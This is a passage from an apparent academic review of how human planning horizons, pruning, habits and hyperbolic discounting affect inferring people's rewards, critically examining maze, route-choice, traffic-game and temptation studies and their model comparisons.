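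Every model was fitted to each person separately and tested with fivefold cross-validation. Each model was fitted to four fifths of a person's decisions and used to predict the remaining fifth, and this was repeated until every decision had been predicted. The score is the total log-likelihood of the held-out decisions, where higher is better.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People analyzed | 116 | 100 |
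| Mazes | 40, mostly with two rooms | 23, with four to ten rooms |
| Decisions per person | 51.5 | 70 |
| Leading planner | Discounting | Probability weighting |
| Lead over the best one-step rule | 47 | 262 |
| Average fitted b | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In Experiment 1, discounting also had a lower total NLL than full planning, by 764. This is about 0.13 per decision over roughly 6,000 decisions, a substantial difference given that guessing at random between two rooms gives an NLL of 0.69. The comparison is fairer to the Boltzmann model than the Overcooked test was, because Kryven and colleagues fitted β to each person instead of setting it in advance. But they also chose mazes that would expose the weakness of full planning. Pilot tests had shown that people favor nearby rooms, so in the simplest two-room mazes they always made the larger room farther away and at least as good a choice. The gap would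 probably be smaller in a random set of mazes.

The planning model's lead over the best one-step rule was only 0.008 per decision, because a maze with two rooms leaves little to plan. Experiment 2 therefore used bigger mazes in which the first choice was always between rooms of equal size at equal distance. One-step rules rate these rooms equally, so only a model that plans further ahead can favor the one that leads somewhere better. The planning model's lead rose to about 0.04 per decision, which is good evidence that people look beyond the next room.

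The evidence that they discount what they see there is weaker. Kryven and colleagues write that the best-fitting models all include a discount rate, but in Experiment 2 the planner whose predictions correlated best with people's first choices was probability weighting, which has no discount. The two models can also predict the same choice. In the two-room example, a person with full foresight also goes to A first if b is below about 0.65, because the 80% chance that the exit is in B seems lower to them. At b = 0.35, the average in Experiment 2, going to A first seems to take 5.9 steps and going to B first 7.1. So even when the observer knows the reward, going to A first doesn't show whether the person is shortsighted or misjudges the odds. Kryven and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and don't rule out that misperceived numbers or probabilities affect people's plans.

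One maze in Experiment 1 does separate discounting from probability weighting. It had two rooms, each 5 steps away with 6 hidden tiles, but one was long and the other compact. The exit could be 6 steps further on in the long room and at most 2 in the compact one. Full planning and probability weighting both predict no preference, since the person may have to search both rooms anyway. Discounting predicts that people will search the compact room first because doing so puts off the longer walk. The maze appeared twice, once rotated, and 71% and 68% of people went to the compact room first. However, a one-step rule that counted the average distance to the tiles inside a room would predict the same preference, and the study did not test such a rule.

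Another problem is that the typical discount explains the direction of the preference better than its strength. *Adventures of human planners in Maze Search Task* (Kryven, Yu and colleagues), an earlier analysis of the 40-maze experiment, reports a median γ of 0.88 and a median β of 1.05. If the exit is on average 3.5 steps away in the long room and 1.5 in the compact one, a person with those median values would choose the compact room only 53% of the time. Some people discount much more than the median, which would raise the average across people.

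The median values also show how shortsighted choices can look like noisy ones. The median β under full planning is 0.50, about half its value under the discounting model. In the two-room example, full planning with that β predicts that the person goes to B first 64% of the time. The discounting model predicts 66% with its own median values and the earlier paper's slightly different cost formula. These predictions are too close for an ordinary choice like this one to distinguish the models, so an analyst who assumes full planning may conclude that people are careless rather than shortsighted.

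Decision times are separate evidence for a limited horizon. In Experiment 2, people whose fitted γ was 0.1 higher took about 53 milliseconds longer before their first move and 13 milliseconds less over each later decision, as one would expect if they planned more at the start. But the regressions treat thousands of decisions from 100 people as independent, so the very small p-values overstate the evidence.

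The best model also differed from person to person. In the earlier analysis, a model with both discounting and probability weighting predicted a quarter of the participants best, more than any other model, and it predicted 83% of all participants better than full planning did. A one-step rule that combines distance and size was the best predictor for about a fifth. On average, people took 459 steps over the 40 mazes, compared with 414 for the full planner and 437 for a rule of always going to the largest room. So people did not outperform this simple rule, even though models that look ahead predicted their behavior better.

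### Stopping at a large loss

The maze models assume that foresight is limited equally in every direction. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head*, Huys, Eshel and colleagues (2012) tested whether people stop thinking ahead sooner when they come to something unpleasant. Their 46 participants first learned to move between six states using two buttons. Each move then brought a known gain or loss, and participants had to collect as much as they could in two to eight moves, choosing among up to 256 sequences.

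The basic short-horizon model gives the person a probability x of stopping at each step:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + (1 − x) max Q(s′, a′)

This is the averaged version of random stopping, so 1 − x acts as a discount factor. Huys and colleagues then let x take one value after the largest loss and another after every other outcome. They call stopping at a large loss "pruning" because it removes a whole branch of possible futures from consideration.

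For one group, the largest loss was 70 pence. One path began with this loss, followed by a loss of 20 and a gain of 140, for a total of 50, while the best alternative totaled −20. If a person stops looking ahead only after large losses, with probability x, they value the first path at −70 + (1 − x) × 120, which falls below −20 once x exceeds 0.58. A person who prunes that much gives up 70 pence to avoid the initial loss.

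People chose the action with the higher value under full look-ahead 77% of the time. Adding a general tendency to stop looking ahead improved the model, and adding a separate tendency to stop after large losses (pruning) improved it further. The best model also included an attraction to states that had usually led to rewards, and it matched 91% of choices. Pruning was no weaker in the groups where it cost money than in a group where it cost nothing, so Huys and colleagues describe it as a reflex rather than a sensible way to save effort.

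Pruning matters for reward inference because it looks like a strong dislike of losses. Someone who stops planning at a loss of 100 ignores the gain of 140 that follows and values the pair at −100. An observer who assumes full look-ahead has to count the loss as −240 to explain the same choices. Huys and colleagues tested whether loss aversion could explain the behavior by fitting a personal value for each amount of money, which makes part of the reward unknown. Adding pruning still improved the model. In the model with pruning, people weighed the largest loss about 1.4 times as heavily as an equal gain, compared with 2.4 times in the example.

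None of these results comes from held-out data. Huys and colleagues compared models with an integrated Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which averages the fit over the likely parameter values and subtracts a penalty for each extra group-level parameter. They say their model "predicts" only in the sense that it bases each prediction on past choices, because the predicted choices were also used to fit it. *A comparison of ‘pruning’ during multi-step planning in depressed and healthy individuals* replicated the main finding in new participants, with both groups pruning after large losses to the same degree. It did not replicate the attraction to previously rewarding states, since including that attraction made the model worse by the same kind of measure that Huys and colleagues used.

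### Habits beyond the horizon

A short-horizon model also needs a value for whatever lies past the horizon. Setting it to zero, the obvious choice, fails in a task from *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum* (Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues, 2016). Participants made two choices in a row to reach one of four final states, only one of which held a reward at any time. The reward stayed in place for about five rounds and then moved. A model that looks one step ahead and counts the rest as zero gives both options at the first choice the same value, so it predicts random first choices, but people did much better than chance.

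Keramati and colleagues propose that people plan for k steps and then fall back on habit:

Q(s_0, a_0) = r_0 + γr_1 + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k Q_habit(s_k, a_k)

The last term is a running estimate of how well an action has worked in the past, which the person can recall without planning further ahead. When k = 0, the person acts purely from habit, and when k is large enough, the person plans to the end of the task.

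The task separates these possibilities because each choice led to its usual next state 70% of the time and to a different one 30% of the time. After a reward, the three kinds of person do different things at the next first choice:

| How the person reached the reward | Full planning | One step, then habit | Habit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual, then usual | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual, then unusual | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
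| Unusual, then usual | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Unusual, then unusual | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

A full planner aims for the final state that held the reward. Someone who plans only one step ahead aims for the middle state that came before it, even if that state seldom leads to the reward. An observer who assumes full planning could wrongly infer that the person likes the middle state, when they are only relying on an outdated estimate of its value.

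Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each choice and another fifteen had 0.7 seconds. In both groups, the best model mixed full planning with a strategy of planning one step and then relying on habit. The shorter time limit shifted the mixture toward the second strategy. As in Huys and colleagues' study, the comparison used an integrated BIC and no held-out data. The pattern of repeats and switches, analyzed without fitting a model, showed the same shift after rewarded rounds.

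*Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence from a simpler two-choice version of such tasks and notes that people who seem to act from habit may instead be planning with a wrong idea of how the task works. It also describes an experiment in which people traced a path through a moving lattice of disks, earning more for larger disks. Participants tended to save effort by planning fewer steps or updating their plans less often, rather than by calculating less precisely. This supports modeling people under pressure with a short horizon rather than extra noise.

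### Depth that changes with the problem

Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* that how far ahead a person plans varies with the problem. An observer who measures a person's horizon in a task with a known reward therefore cannot assume the same horizon when inferring rewards elsewhere. Participants had 60 seconds to draw a path through a grid that collected every "gem" without passing through the same point twice. Always heading for the nearest gem solved some of the 90 puzzles but led to a dead end in others, which called for planning up to eight gems ahead.

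The researchers built eight planners that were identical except for their depth. A planner of depth n finds the shortest path that collects n gems, follows it, and then plans again. They ran each planner 500 times on every puzzle and compared the number of gems it collected before getting stuck with the number people collected before they first turned back. The analysis covered the 65 of 160 recruits who had tried at least 80 puzzles, a group that may have been unusually persistent.

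For puzzles of every required depth from 1 to 8, the planner that most often fitted people best was the one with the minimum depth needed. Always using this minimum depth also ranked better across the puzzles than using any fixed depth. Part of this agreement may arise because people solved the puzzles. Anyone who solves a puzzle without turning back collects all the gems, whatever their method, and planners below the minimum depth can't collect them all. Eluchans and colleagues similarly caution that their results don't identify the method people use.

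The study held out no data, and its main comparison had no complexity penalty. This matters less than usual because the planners had no parameters to fit to people and the puzzle itself determined the minimum depth. The researchers did penalize complexity when they added random errors to the planners. The errors improved the fit, and the best-fitting error rate was higher for puzzles that needed deeper planning. With errors included, however, a fixed depth of eight did about as well as the adaptive rule. People may therefore plan only as far as they need to, or they may always try to plan far ahead and make more mistakes on hard puzzles.

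People's paths between gems also departed from what the scoring rewarded. Participants scored higher for finishing faster, yet whether a point lay on a shortest path was the worst of seven measures for predicting which points they would pass through, below even a random choice among points on possible solutions. The best measure favored points with many well-connected neighbors. Eluchans and colleagues suggest that people were keeping their options open in case the plan failed, though an observer could conclude that they enjoy the busy parts of the grid. If they are right, someone with a short horizon may partly make up for it by choosing positions from which a mistake is easy to fix.

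Some apparent failures of foresight may involve no planning at all. *No Plan, Yet Human* (2026) applied a robotics model, which reacts to the current situation without looking ahead, to a clinical planning task with 24 problems. It fitted the model to 22 problems at a time and predicted which of the two held-out problems people would find harder. For groups with reduced planning ability, the reactive model ordered the held-out problems better than an exhaustive search did, especially when difficulty was measured by the number of unnecessary moves. Unlike the three preceding studies, this one tests its predictions on new problems, but it predicts a problem's average difficulty, not a person's next move.

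## Short planning horizons when the reward is learned: road routes and simulated traffic

In the maze and laboratory tasks, the experimenters set the reward, so they only had to work out how people planned. On real roads, a model also has to learn the reward because nobody sets it, so a better prediction may come from the learned reward instead of the planner model.

### Noisy for H steps, then the best route

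By far the most data comes from Google Maps. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, treat each road segment as a state and each turn as an action. Rewards are zero or negative, so they work like costs. The destination is known and there is no discounting. Their method, receding horizon inverse planning (RHIP), has a horizon H and works in four steps:

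1. For every segment s, find the route to the destination with the highest total reward, and call that total v_0(s).
2. For h = 1 up to H, compute Q_h(s, a) = r(s, a) + v_(h−1)(s′) and then v_h(s) = ln Σ exp(Q_h(s, a)).
3. Simulate a driver who picks each turn with probability proportional to exp(Q_H(s, a)) for H steps, and who then follows the best route to the destination.
4. Adjust the reward so that the simulated trips use the same kinds of road as the recorded ones, and start again.

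Three settings of H reproduce older methods. With H = 0, the simulated driver always follows the best route, as in maximum margin planning, which also adds a safety margin to the reward. With H = 1, the driver chooses the next turn by a softmax over optimal values, as in Bayesian IRL. With H = ∞, RHIP becomes the maximum-entropy model over whole routes. RHIP therefore includes both formulas that researchers call "Boltzmann-rational", as well as the models with H between 1 and ∞.

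The earlier hallway example, with one exit on the left and three equally good ones on the right, shows what happens at intermediate horizons. Suppose the exits are routes to a destination and the road on the right later splits into three. With H = 10, the driver goes right three times out of four if the road splits after 5 segments, as in the maximum-entropy model, but half the time if it splits after 15, as in Bayesian IRL.

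H controls how many of the coming turns are noisy, and so how far ahead it helps a road to have several good continuations. It does not limit how far the driver looks ahead, because the values in step 1 already include every segment up to the destination. A traffic jam 60 segments away counts in full whether H is 1 or 100. Barnes and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one by James MacGlashan and Michael Littman, which assumes zero reward beyond the horizon. That assumption would be strange for driving, because the average car trip in the Google data has about 100 segments, and a driver who ignored everything after the tenth would usually have no reason to head toward the destination.

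### What the Google Maps comparison found

The trips came from two weeks of people using the app's navigation mode, on a road network of about 200 million states. Barnes and colleagues split the trips evenly by date into training and evaluation sets, then trained on 110 million routes and evaluated on 10 million. A split by date tests predictions of new trips on roads covered in training, which is easier than predicting trips in a new city. People in navigation mode see a suggested route, so the model may partly be predicting how often they follow it.

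The researchers compared planners in nine metropolitan areas, because training on the whole world was too expensive. A prediction counts as accurate only if it matches the driver's entire route. These are the results for cars:

| Planner | Accuracy, linear reward | Accuracy, richest reward | NLL, linear reward | NLL, richest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin (H = 0) | .4244 | .4682 | – | – |
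| Bayesian IRL (H = 1) | .4524 | .4988 | 3.933 | 2.970 |
| Maximum entropy (H = ∞) | .4521 | .5007 | 4.441 | 2.889 |
| RHIP | .4552 | .5030 | 3.930 | 2.881 |

For comparison, the fastest route matched 40% of trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns raised this to 43%. In a separate comparison of horizons, the model with H = 10 was the most accurate and trained 70% faster than the maximum-entropy model.

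The accuracy columns test the planners only indirectly, because the researchers predicted the single best route under the learned reward whichever planner they used in training. Accuracy therefore shows which planner led to the most useful reward, while the NLL evaluates the planner's own probabilities.

Changing the reward affected accuracy much more than changing the horizon did. Replacing the linear reward with the richest one raised RHIP's accuracy by nearly .05, whereas the three noisy planners were within about .004 of each other with the richest reward. Removing noise had a larger effect than changing the horizon: maximum margin planning, which allows none, was .031 less accurate than Bayesian IRL.

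A flexible reward seems able to make up for a poor planner. The maximum-entropy model's NLL is 0.51 worse than Bayesian IRL's with the linear reward, but 0.08 better with the richest reward. For mopeds and scooters, however, the maximum-entropy model's NLL is still 0.23 worse with the richest reward.

RHIP's lead in accuracy is also uncertain. For cars, RHIP beats the maximum-entropy model by .0023, or about 830 routes out of 360,000, with a p-value of .051. For two-wheelers, it beats Bayesian IRL by .0018, with a p-value of .122. Barnes and colleagues call both leads statistically significant, which requires a more lenient threshold than the usual .05. They point out that the test is conservative, because it treats the models' results as independent when all the models predicted the same routes. But they tried horizons of 2, 10 and 100, and if they picked the best one using the evaluation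 routes, the lead is slightly inflated.

Barnes and colleagues suggest that H = 10 does well because people consider all routes within some distance and approximate beyond it. Another possible explanation is that RHIP is easier to train. The maximum-entropy model sums over every possible route, including routes that loop. If every junction offers two ways on and every segment has reward −c, there are about 2^n routes of n segments, each with weight exp(−cn), and the total is finite only if c is greater than ln 2, or about 0.69. Barnes and colleagues prove a general version of this condition, and they saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero. A finite H avoids this problem. The condition also restricts the inferred reward, because the maximum-entropy model cannot represent drivers for whom an extra segment lowers the reward very little.

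The richest reward combines a neural network with a separate adjustment for every road segment, with about 360 million parameters in total. Some of these adjustments correct errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned a large positive reward for driving through it. This reward corrects the predicted route, but it isn't evidence that drivers prefer to go through the gate. The adjustments can also make the model overconfident. When RHIP used them without the neural network, its accuracy was .493 but its NLL was 26.7, compared with 3.93 for the linear reward.

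### Discounting the rest of the trip

Transport researchers have models in which travelers give less weight to the far end of a trip. Their recursive logit model is closely related to maximum-entropy IRL, and *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) describes route choice as an inverse shortest path problem with noisy data. The discounted version keeps the soft maximum but sets the discount factor γ below 1, so the value of the remaining trip shrinks at every link (a stretch of street between two junctions).

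A penalty 20 links ahead keeps 82% of its weight with γ = 0.99, 44% with γ = 0.96, and 12% with γ = 0.90. Tsukida and Hato (2022), in *Spatial Transferability of Normalized Time-Discounted Recursive Logit Model*, object that existing models assume the same travel time between all intersections, so they discount a long block no more than a short one.

Oyama and Hato (2017), in *A discounted recursive logit model for dynamic gridlock network analysis*, fitted the discounted model to Tokyo taxi trips on March 4, 2011, and on March 11, the day of the Great East Japan Earthquake. The estimated γ was lower in the gridlock after the earthquake. They attribute short-sighted choices in such conditions to drivers' lack of experience and information, so γ may reflect what drivers know as much as how far ahead they plan. Drivers' preferences may also have changed that day, for example if they avoided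 roads that looked dangerous, and if the model's reward is wrong, this could appear as a change in γ.

Oyama (2023), in *Global path preference and local response*, tested discounting on 410 walks in central Yokohama. The reward had weights for distance, crosswalks, sidewalk width and greenery, which a neural network measured from street-level photographs. With a discount factor γ between 0.96 and 0.99, the model fitted slightly better than with no discounting, but below 0.96 the fit steadily worsened. Oyama scored the model on the same walks used to estimate the weights, so the slight improvement is weak evidence for discounting. The decline below 0.96 is more informative because it suggests that these pedestrians considered most of the route.

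Oyama did use held-out walks to test a different kind of short horizon, which applies to only one part of the reward. In this model, people plan the whole route using distance, crosswalks and sidewalk width, but they notice greenery only when they reach a junction and can see the next streets. The probability of taking a street is then

π(a | s) ∝ exp(r_planned(s, a) + r_noticed(s, a) + V(s′))

where V, the value of the rest of the walk, includes only the planned part of the reward. Across 20 random splits of the data, the average NLL per walk was 3.981 when the model assumed that people plan for greenery and 3.973 when it assumed that they only notice it. Giving the planned part its own noise level lowered the score to 3.965. With 82 held-out walks in each split, even the larger of these improvements adds up to only about 1.3 units of log-likelihood, which is little evidence either way.

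The inferred value of greenery changes much more than the predictions do. Ten percentage points more greenery are worth 2.1 extra meters per 100 meters walked if people plan for it, and 3.7 to 4.0 meters if they only notice it. People who plan for greenery should be willing to make detours to reach it, so under the planning model, a low number of detours implies that they don't care much about it. The model in which people only notice greenery doesn't predict detours. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so there may be no real difference, but the two estimates could still lead a city to make different decisions about planting trees.

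The two models also make different predictions about where adding trees would change people's routes. In Oyama's simulations, adding greenery to part of an avenue attracted walkers from a parallel avenue if they planned for it. If they noticed the greenery but didn't plan for it, almost nobody switched until the connecting streets became greener too. These changes were only simulated, so the predictions remain untested.

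Simulations can show how much a wrong assumption about planning distorts the estimated weights, because the true weights are known. Oyama simulated drivers who noticed road capacity only at junctions and gave it a weight of 2.0. A model that assumed they planned for capacity in advance estimated a weight of 0.78. A model that allowed for both possibilities estimated 1.94 for capacity noticed at junctions and 0.03 for capacity planned for in advance, so 2,400 trips per sample were enough to distinguish the two.

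Nobody appears to have published a comparison of discounted and undiscounted route-choice models on held-out trips by real travelers. Researchers have tested other changes to recursive logit on held-out trips. For example, *A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) uses 20 random splits of car trips from Borlänge, Sweden, to test a penalty for choice aversion.

### One reward and several planning depths

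Kim and colleagues come closer to testing short foresight on held-out data. Besides their road-crossing game, they used recordings of 47 people playing a highway game. The player drives past 35 other cars on a three-lane road and chooses every 0.2 seconds whether to change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. The researchers held out 4 of the 22 traffic scenarios.

They start from adversarial IRL (AIRL), which trains two neural networks against each other. The first learns to distinguish the person's actions from simulated ones and supplies the reward. The second is a policy that learns to earn that reward, which makes its actions harder to distinguish from the person's.

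Kim and colleagues replace the single policy with four policies that share one reward, and they train a separate set for each participant. The policies have planning depths of 2, 3, 5 and 10 steps in the crossing game and 12, 16, 20 and 24 steps in the highway game. During training, a policy of depth h adds up the rewards over the next h steps and uses another network, called a critic, to estimate the value of everything after that. The researchers then freeze the policies and fit a "router", which gives each depth a probability in each state:

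π(a | s) = Σ p(h | s) π_h(a | s)

Depth limits planning less strictly here than in the laboratory models, because the critic still accounts for what happens later. Kim and colleagues show that with a perfect critic, the expected training signal would be the same at every depth. Depth therefore matters only because the critics are imperfect, and a shallower policy relies more on its critic's estimates.

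On held-out episodes, the models scored as follows:

| Model | Crossing: NLL | Crossing: top-1 | Highway: NLL | Highway: top-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL | 15.67 | .549 | 4.42 | .629 |
| One depth (5 or 12 steps) | 2.11 | .610 | 2.68 | .654 |
| Mixture fixed for each episode | 1.66 | .617 | 1.74 | .675 |
| Mixture that varies by state | 1.58 | .647 | 1.51 | .718 |
| Behavior cloning | 0.95 | .689 | 0.62 | .794 |

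The state-dependent mixture predicts people much better than standard AIRL does, but only slightly better than a uniform guess over five actions, which scores 1.61. Standard AIRL is far worse than guessing. A predictor that uses only how often people take each action overall would score about 1.27 in the crossing game and 0.77 in the highway game, which beats every model in the table that learns a reward. In the highway game, people did nothing 79% of the time, so always predicting "nothing" would be as accurate as behavior cloning and more accurate than the mixture.

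### Shorter foresight or less confidence

Standard AIRL's NLL is so high because the model gives almost no probability to the person's action when its top prediction is wrong. In the crossing game, its top prediction was right 55% of the time. For the overall NLL to average 15.67, the misses must have averaged about 35, which corresponds to a probability of around 10^−15 for the person's action.

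Much of this could be fixed without changing the planning horizon. Suppose we keep standard AIRL's top prediction in every state, but give it a probability of .549, to match its accuracy, and divide the rest equally among the other four actions. Its NLL drops to 1.31, below the mixture's 1.58. The same correction brings the mixture to 1.14. In the highway game, the corrected scores are 1.17 for standard AIRL and 0.99 for the mixture. After this correction, the mixture's advantage is a little under 0.2 per action in each game, instead of 14.1 and 2.9.

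The single-depth policies show the effect of a shorter depth without mixing at prediction time. In the crossing game, a depth of 5 accounts for nearly all of the drop in NLL and for .061 of the .098 gain in accuracy. This is the study's best evidence for short foresight, but the test doesn't isolate depth, because the researchers trained the policy and its reward jointly with the other three depths. In the highway game, a depth of 12 raises accuracy by only .025. Some of that gain may come from omitting AIRL's potential-shaping term, as the new method does, rather than from depth, because standard AIRL reached .644 when the researchers removed the term.

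Mixing has a larger effect on NLL in the highway game. In two training runs, Kim and colleagues also tried giving the four policies equal weight in every state. On average, this lowered the NLL from 2.68 for a single depth to 1.56. Letting the weights depend on the state lowered it only slightly further, to 1.47, so equal weighting produced more than 90% of the improvement over a single depth. Equal weighting also did better than choosing the weights once at the start of each episode, which gave an NLL of 1.72.

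Averaging helps because it limits the loss from a confident mistake. If one policy gives the person's action a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.4, their losses are 9.2 and 0.9, but an equal mixture has a loss of 1.6. Averaging would help any group of policies that make different mistakes, whether or not they differ in foresight. A useful control would be to average several standard AIRL policies from different random starts, or to refit β for a single one, but the study's baselines include neither.

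The state-dependent weights do more for accuracy. In one highway run, accuracy was .651 for a single depth, .688 for equal weights and .720 for weights that varied by state. The best policy to imitate therefore depends on the situation, but that doesn't show that people change how far ahead they plan, because the policies differ in style as well as depth. When a car was next to them in the crossing game, people moved backward or sideways 7% of the time, compared with about 5% for the policies of depth 2 and 3 and more than 20% for the policy of depth 10. A router fitted to people's actions would give more weight to the shallow policies in these states even if people were planning far ahead.

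The router also responded to nearby cars in opposite ways in the two games, shifting toward shallow policies in the crossing game and toward deep ones on the highway. Kim and colleagues found that participants whose inferred depth varied more in the crossing game reported less anxiety (correlation −0.30, p = .033), which might suggest that depth measures something real. But the result depends on how long they trained the router. The version that stopped early predicted held-out actions best (NLL 1.50), but the correlation with anxiety was only −0.08. After 10,000 training steps, the correlation was −0.34, but the NLL had risen to 2.20.

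The ranking changes when the models play whole episodes. People got across the road in 52% of held-out episodes. Standard AIRL succeeded about 79% of the time, the state-dependent mixture 60% and behavior cloning 38%. Standard AIRL outperforms people, as the reward-based models of Overcooked and Minecraft players do, and the mixture removes most of that excess. Behavior cloning predicts single actions best, but its small errors seem to add up over an episode. Individuals differ widely, and eight held-out episodes per person are too few to show which model best matches each player's success rate.

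### Rewards learned under the two planners

For each participant, Kim and colleagues also compared the reward from standard AIRL with the reward from the new method. They calculated the correlation between the two over all five actions in the states that the participant had visited:

| Comparison | Crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AIRL and the new method | .75 | .86 |
| Two runs of standard AIRL | .85 | .83 |
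| Two runs of the new method | .80 | .87 |

On the highway, changing the planner altered the inferred reward about as much as rerunning the same method did. In the crossing game, changing the planner had a somewhat larger effect than rerunning. For all 52 participants, the rewards inferred by the two methods matched less closely than the rewards from repeated runs of standard AIRL.

The learned rewards also don't simply match how often people took each action. Kim and colleagues sorted the crossing game into ten kinds of situation, according to whether the person was on the road and how close the nearest car was. Both rewards were higher for moving forward than for doing nothing in all ten, even though people did nothing more often than they moved forward in six of them. Under both methods, waiting is therefore part of a plan to get across rather than something people enjoy.

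Agreement between the methods is still weak evidence that either reward is correct. Both learn from the same actions with the same kind of network, so they could make the same mistakes. During training, the policies also received a penalty for collisions on top of the learned reward and, in the crossing game, a bonus for getting across. This gave both planners the same incentive to avoid cars, whatever reward they learned, so the study doesn't test the learned rewards alone. And since the critics let even the shallow policies take later rewards into account, the comparison doesn't test planners that differ more sharply, such as one that ignores everything beyond a fixed step.

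With a correlation of .75, one reward explains only 56% of the variance in the other, so the two can still disagree in ways that matter. They disagreed most about people standing off the road with a car very close, which is when foresight should matter a lot. On a scale from −1 to 1, the preference for moving forward over doing nothing was 0.20 under standard AIRL and 0.05 under the new method. The correlation also doesn't cover states that participants never visited, and an analyst would need the rewards in those states to predict how participants would cross a different kind of road. Kim and colleagues don't treat the learned reward as a person's true reward or transfer it to games with different dynamics.

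## Time-inconsistent planning: hyperbolic discounting, temptation and plans that are abandoned

Unlike people with a short horizon, who don't see the later part of a plan, some people see the whole plan and prefer it, but drop it once something more immediate comes within reach. Hyperbolic discounting is the usual model of this behavior. Abandoned plans make it hard for an observer to infer what the person prefers, because the plan and the final choice imply different preferences.

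### Why preferences reverse

Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30. Suppose this person discounts by 1/(1 + kd), with k = 1 and d in days. Tomorrow's $110 is worth $55 today, so the person prefers $100 now. When the dates are a month away, the $100 is worth 100/31 = $3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = $3.44, so the person prefers the $110. A one-day delay halves a reward's value if it starts today, but reduces it by only 3% if it starts in 30 days. The person switches to the $100 once it is less than nine days away.

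An exponential discounter never switches, because moving both rewards n days further away multiplies both values by γ^n and leaves their order unchanged. The person waits for the $110 at every delay if γ is above 0.91 per day, and at no delay if it is below.

Exponential discounting is the only kind that always keeps preferences consistent over time, an earlier result noted in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025). A fixed planning horizon therefore makes preferences inconsistent too. With a horizon of three steps, a reward four steps away counts for nothing now and in full one step later.

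### Naive and sophisticated planners

The discount curve alone doesn't determine what a person does over several steps, because it also matters whether they foresee their own change of mind. Evans and colleagues model both cases with one pair of equations, in which d is how far in the future the person imagines acting:

Q_d(s, a) = r(s, a)/(1 + kd) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) Σ π_next(a′ | s′) Q_(d+1)(s′, a′)

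π_d(a | s) ∝ exp(β Q_d(s, a))

The person always acts on π_0, since an action taken now has no delay. The two planners differ only in π_next, the person's prediction of their own next choice:

- A naive planner uses π_(d+1), which assumes that their future self will weigh rewards as they do now.
- A sophisticated planner uses π_0, which correctly assumes that their future self will treat that moment as the present.

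Evans and colleagues illustrate the difference with a person walking to lunch on a grid that has a vegetarian cafe and two identical donut shops, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start, while D2 is beside the shortest route to the cafe. Alice, who is naive, sets off along the shortest route to the cafe but turns into D2 on the way. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids D2, and she reaches the cafe.

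The same preferences can produce both walks. Suppose, for example, that a donut is worth 10, a meal at the cafe is worth 19, k is 1 and neither person makes random errors.

| Destination | Steps from start | Value at start | Steps from the turn-off to D2 | Value at the turn-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 5 | 1.67 | – | – |
| D2 | 6 | 1.43 | 1 | 5.00 |
| Cafe, short route | 8 | 2.11 | 3 | 4.75 |
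| Cafe, long route | 10 | 1.73 | – | – |

At the start, the short route to the cafe has the highest value, so Alice takes it. Five steps later, the donut is worth more to her than the cafe, and she goes into D2. Beth foresees that the short route would end at D2, which is worth only 1.43 to her at the start, so she compares the long route (1.73) with D1 (1.67) and takes the long route.

If the long route didn't exist, Beth would go straight to D1, even though a meal at the cafe is worth almost twice as much to her as a donut. An observer who assumed consistent planning would conclude that she prefers donuts.

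Each walk occurs only if the cafe's value falls within a narrow range. With these distances, that range is 15 to 20 for Alice and 18.3 to 20 for Beth. If the value is above 20, both walk past D2 without stopping.

### Inferring preferences from inconsistent choices

Evans and colleagues jointly infer a person's preferences and whether the person is a naive planner, a sophisticated planner or one who doesn't discount. In their model, each restaurant has one utility on arrival and another a step later, which can represent food that is tempting now but less rewarding afterward.

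The model infers from Alice's walk that either her choices are very noisy or she is naive and likes the cafe somewhat more than donuts. A consistent planner who wanted donuts would have gone to D1. An observer who doesn't know what Beth believes could also explain her walk by supposing that she was heading for a noodle shop she didn't know was closed.

In another example, a person goes to a donut shop in two episodes and takes Beth's long route to the cafe in a third. The model gives a probability of only 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe, so three episodes leave the preference uncertain. Lowering the prior probability of very noisy choices raises this probability. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as noise, which makes its predictions of future choices vague.

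Evans and colleagues then asked people to interpret the same walks. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the walker knew the area and had chosen the cafe twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which Alice gave in to temptation and Beth avoided it. In the second experiment, which left out this background, 31 people explained a version of Alice's walk and 40 explained a version of Beth's. They mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the model ranked these three explanations highest.

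In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three episodes, and 54% inferred that the person preferred the cafe. The paper gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points, but if each person gave one answer, the 95% margin is about 14 points. The result is therefore compatible with an even split, though it suggests that many people did more than count visits.

These experiments tested how people explain the behavior of two invented characters, Alice and Beth, not whether either planner predicts people's own behavior. Skalse and Abate also leave open which planner fits humans best.

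### Discount curves and held-out choices

The held-out evidence comes from a simpler task, in which people choose between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. No later decision follows for them to foresee, so models of naive and sophisticated planners predict the same choices. These choices can therefore test the discount curve but not whether people are naive or sophisticated.

In *Money Earlier or Later?*, Ericson, White and colleagues (2015) asked each of 1,000 online participants 25 hypothetical questions, such as whether they would take $5 today or $10 in four weeks. The amounts ranged from one cent to $100,000, and the delays from zero to six weeks. Each of five groups saw a different wording. The researchers fitted each model to a random 75% of the choices, tested it on the other 25%, and repeated this 100 times.

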